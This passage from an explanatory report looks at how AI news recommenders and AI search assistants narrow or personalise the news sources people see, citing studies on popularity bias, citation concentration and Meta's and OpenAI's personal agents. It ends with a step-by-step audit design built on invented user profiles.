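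Stored profiles matter most when the user gives the assistant nothing to search for. In *Intent-Driven Semantic ID Generation for Grounded Conversational News Recommendation*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2026) sorted requests to a Chinese news assistant into six types, only one of which contained usable search terms. The others were requests such as "what else?" or "something different". Their system answers these using the articles a user has clicked on and a profile of more than 25 features, including demographic details.

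Users who haven't clicked on anything get recommendations based only on their profiles. Two nurses of the same age in the same town could therefore receive similar news without being connected. An auditor might wrongly attribute the similarity to shared contacts.

### A preference for what is already popular

An AI recommender can also narrow what people see by giving many of them the same popular items. Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, studied one way this happens, using about 20 million reading sessions from the Japanese news service Nikkei Online in January 2023. Ishihara trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on the sequences of headlines that people had read. Given one headline, the model wrote the next one instead of choosing from a list of current articles.

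The test started from 193,815 different headlines. For each, Ishihara found the article readers had most often opened next, which gave 101,026 different titles. The model produced only 20,689. The entropy of its titles was 7.17, compared with 9.15 for readers' most common choices, so the effective number of titles fell by a factor of at least about four.

One partly garbled headline, from an article about whether our decisions are really our own, came up 25,840 times, or for 13% of the starting points. It followed both a story about Chinese New Year travel and one about job losses at Twitter.

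Ishihara's explanation is that the model memorises the headlines of popular articles because they appear many times in the training data, and then produces them by default in unrelated contexts. Headlines that readers had opened more often were more likely to be reproduced nearly word for word (a correlation of 0.33), and closely reproduced headlines came up for more starting points (0.31). These correlations are moderate, and other features of the headlines could partly explain both.

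Ishihara also trained a version in which no target headline appeared twice. It produced 39,479 different titles, but they were closer in meaning to one another, and the number of exactly correct predictions fell from 2,461 to 81. That version was trained on only about a hundredth as much data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing duplicates.

This evidence comes from one model on one service and does not concern politics. Assistants that search the web have to link to pages that exist. The system by Su and colleagues does too, because it matches the model's output to current articles. That prevents invented headlines, but many requests could still lead to the same few articles.

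### How concentrated the sources are

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), the largest study of news sources in AI search, analysed 366,087 citations from real conversations with 12 models between March and May 2025. Nine percent of the citations led to news outlets.

| Models from | News citations going to the 20 most-cited outlets | Different news outlets cited | Gini coefficient |
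|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 707 | 0.83 |
| Google | 31.9% | 881 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 1,430 | 0.77 |

Reuters supplied 22.8% of the OpenAI models' news citations. Outlets whose links are shared mainly by Republicans supplied at most 1.2% of news citations for any of the three companies' models. In 1,534 comparisons between two answers, users' preferences had no significant association with the political leaning or quality of the news sources, so users' choices may do little to correct either pattern.

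The last two rows of the table show a weakness of the Gini coefficient. Perplexity's models depended less on their top 20 outlets than Google's did and cited far more outlets overall, but had a higher coefficient. Suppose a service cites ten outlets ten times each, which gives a coefficient of 0. Citing another ten outlets once each doubles the number of outlets but raises the coefficient to 0.41. An auditor should report the top outlets' share alongside the coefficient.

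Concentration across all users is also a poor measure of how varied any one person's sources are. Someone whose assistant drew evenly on 20 outlets would get news from a wider mix of sources than most readers in the 2013 browsing study, who relied mainly on one publication.

Measurements from 2026 vary widely by service and type of question. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four services. ChatGPT's citations were the most concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.65, and Copilot's the least, at 0.49. These figures cover all websites, so they don't show that concentration among news outlets has fallen since 2025.

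In that study, ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer, the most of the four. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which used brand-related questions, ChatGPT cited 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini cited 10.1. Because the number of citations varies this much, the auditor should compare equal numbers of links, as with feeds. Hagar, for example, compared the first three.

Sources can also become concentrated when a search company cites its own websites. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, sent 500 everyday queries to both search engines in English and Chinese. In Baidu's summaries for Chinese queries, the most frequent site accounted for 27.1% of source appearances, and the Gini coefficient was 0.90. In Google's summaries for the same queries, the figures were 6.6% and 0.50. Baidu's most-cited sites included its own encyclopaedia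 and question-and-answer service.

### Two users with five sources each

Suppose Nora and Leon, who support opposing parties, ask the same question and each get links to five outlets. The table shows three possible results. The effective number of political sides is calculated from entropy, with left, centre and right as the categories.

| What they see | Outlets per user | Effective number of sides per user | Overlap between them |
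|---|---|---|---|
| The same five outlets: two left, one centre, two right | 5 | 2.9 | 100% |
| Five left-wing outlets for Nora, five right-wing ones for Leon | 5 | 1 | 0% |
| Two left, one centre and two right for each, with no outlet in common | 5 | 2.9 | 0% |

As with feeds, an audit has to report both the variety each user sees and the overlap between users, because neither measure alone is enough to tell all three cases apart.

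Ranking links by contacts' shares risks producing the partisan lists, because Nora's and Leon's contacts tend to share different things. A retrieval system that everyone uses is more likely to produce the shared list. Neither user then sees less variety, but everyone who asks gets the same five outlets, so an error in one of them reaches everyone. If the shared system favours one side, everyone gets the same one-sided list. Hagar's results for Republicans suggest that adding memory can move an assistant from shared lists towards partisan ones.

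Two people can also read similar answers drawn from different sources, so the auditor should compare the text as well as the links. Li and colleagues compared the websites cited by Baidu in Chinese and by Google in both languages, and found that no two collections overlapped by more than 3.4%. Yet the answers to matching questions were fairly close in meaning, with median similarity scores between 0.70 and 0.81, where 1 is the maximum.

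### When contacts matter again

The evidence on social feeds is relevant when an assistant can read a user's social accounts, or when the company that owns it also runs a social network. Meta's personal agent, Muse, meets both conditions. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users choose which apps it connects to, and it remembers what matters to them. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list and account for friends' dietary needs before sending them invitations. Social Media Today reports that it also connects to users' Facebook and Instagram profiles for context.

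Muse can therefore use information about friends, but Meta's announcement does not say that it ranks news or web pages by what friends have shared. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta plans for the underlying model to use content from Instagram, Facebook and Threads, much as Grok uses posts on X. If those posts come from the whole network, homophily among a user's contacts has no direct effect, but if the system favours posts by friends, an auditor has to test for the same narrowing as in a feed.

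What a person's contacts tell an assistant could also affect what that person sees. Facebook extended its privacy policy to Meta's AI features in December 2025, as Naidu (2025) describes in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. Facebook records what other people tell those features about a user, so something Omar types could be added to the information it holds about Nora. Meta says that Muse does not share conversations with its advertising systems, but that promise does not cover feed ranking.

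OpenAI does not own a comparable network of friends' posts, but ChatGPT can use connected apps. OpenAI's help page on these apps lists Google services but no social network, and it does not mention ranking by what contacts shared. If Nora connects her email, a colleague who regularly emails her articles could influence the answers she gets. According to OpenAI, when ChatGPT uses personal context, a list under the answer may show the past chat, saved memory, file or email it used.

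OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can also act on what they find. OpenAI's release notes, *Примітки до релізу* (2026), describe a dot that finds a product and pays for it once the user approves. An auditor should test dots separately from ordinary ChatGPT, because an agent working in the background may search without a question from the user.

### A test for assistants

An auditor can separate the effects of the assistant's memory from those of the user's contacts by asking the assistant the same questions as several invented users and switching each source of personal information on and off.

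1. Write 40 questions, some on politics and some on other subjects, and include a few open requests such as "What's in the news today?"
2. Create three profiles: one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one with an irrelevant fact. Hagar used a houseplant on the user's desk, which had no detectable effect.
3. Give each profile a social account that follows ten others but never posts or likes anything. For the political profiles, eight of the ten share the profile's politics and two do not. The third profile follows gardeners.
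4. Run every question under four settings: no memory or social account, memory only, social account only, and both.
5. Repeat each run five times in a new conversation. Mix the order of the runs at random, so that a change to the assistant during the test affects all the profiles alike.
6. Record the links in order, the text of the answer, and any searches or personal context the service displays.

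This takes 40 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 2,400 runs. The auditor has to restore each profile's memories between runs, since a conversation can create new ones. The auditor also has to control memory and connected accounts separately, because turning memory off in ChatGPT does not disconnect an app.

When both are switched off, answers to different profiles should be as similar as repeated answers to the same profile. If they aren't, the assistant is using something else to tell the profiles apart, such as location or an earlier conversation.

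Auditors need to repeat each question with the same profile because the links can vary by chance. Suppose two runs share 60% of their links on average when the profile is the same, and 45% when the profiles differ. Without the repeats, an auditor might attribute the full 55% difference in links to personalisation, when the profiles account for only 15 points.

Adding questions to an audit usually helps more than repeating the same ones. Hagar used five questions and had 50 pairs of answers for each combination of model and memory. When the memory named a left-leaning publisher, Claude Opus 5.5 cited that publisher among its first three sources in 12 more answers per 100, but the margin of error was plus or minus 14. Halving that margin would take about 200 pairs. The margin also covers only chance variation on those five questions, so it doesn't show how the model would behave on others.

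An assistant might cite different sources after a user connects a social account because it inferred the user's politics from the accounts they follow, not because of what their contacts shared. To test the effect of shares directly, the auditor needs ten colleagues to act as contacts. For each question, the auditor finds two equally relevant articles, picks one at random, and asks some of the colleagues to post it. If the assistant cites the posted article more often than the other one, contacts' shares affect its sources. The auditor can also vary how many colleagues post the article (one, three or six) to see whether the assistant favours articles that more contacts have shared, as a simple link ranker does.
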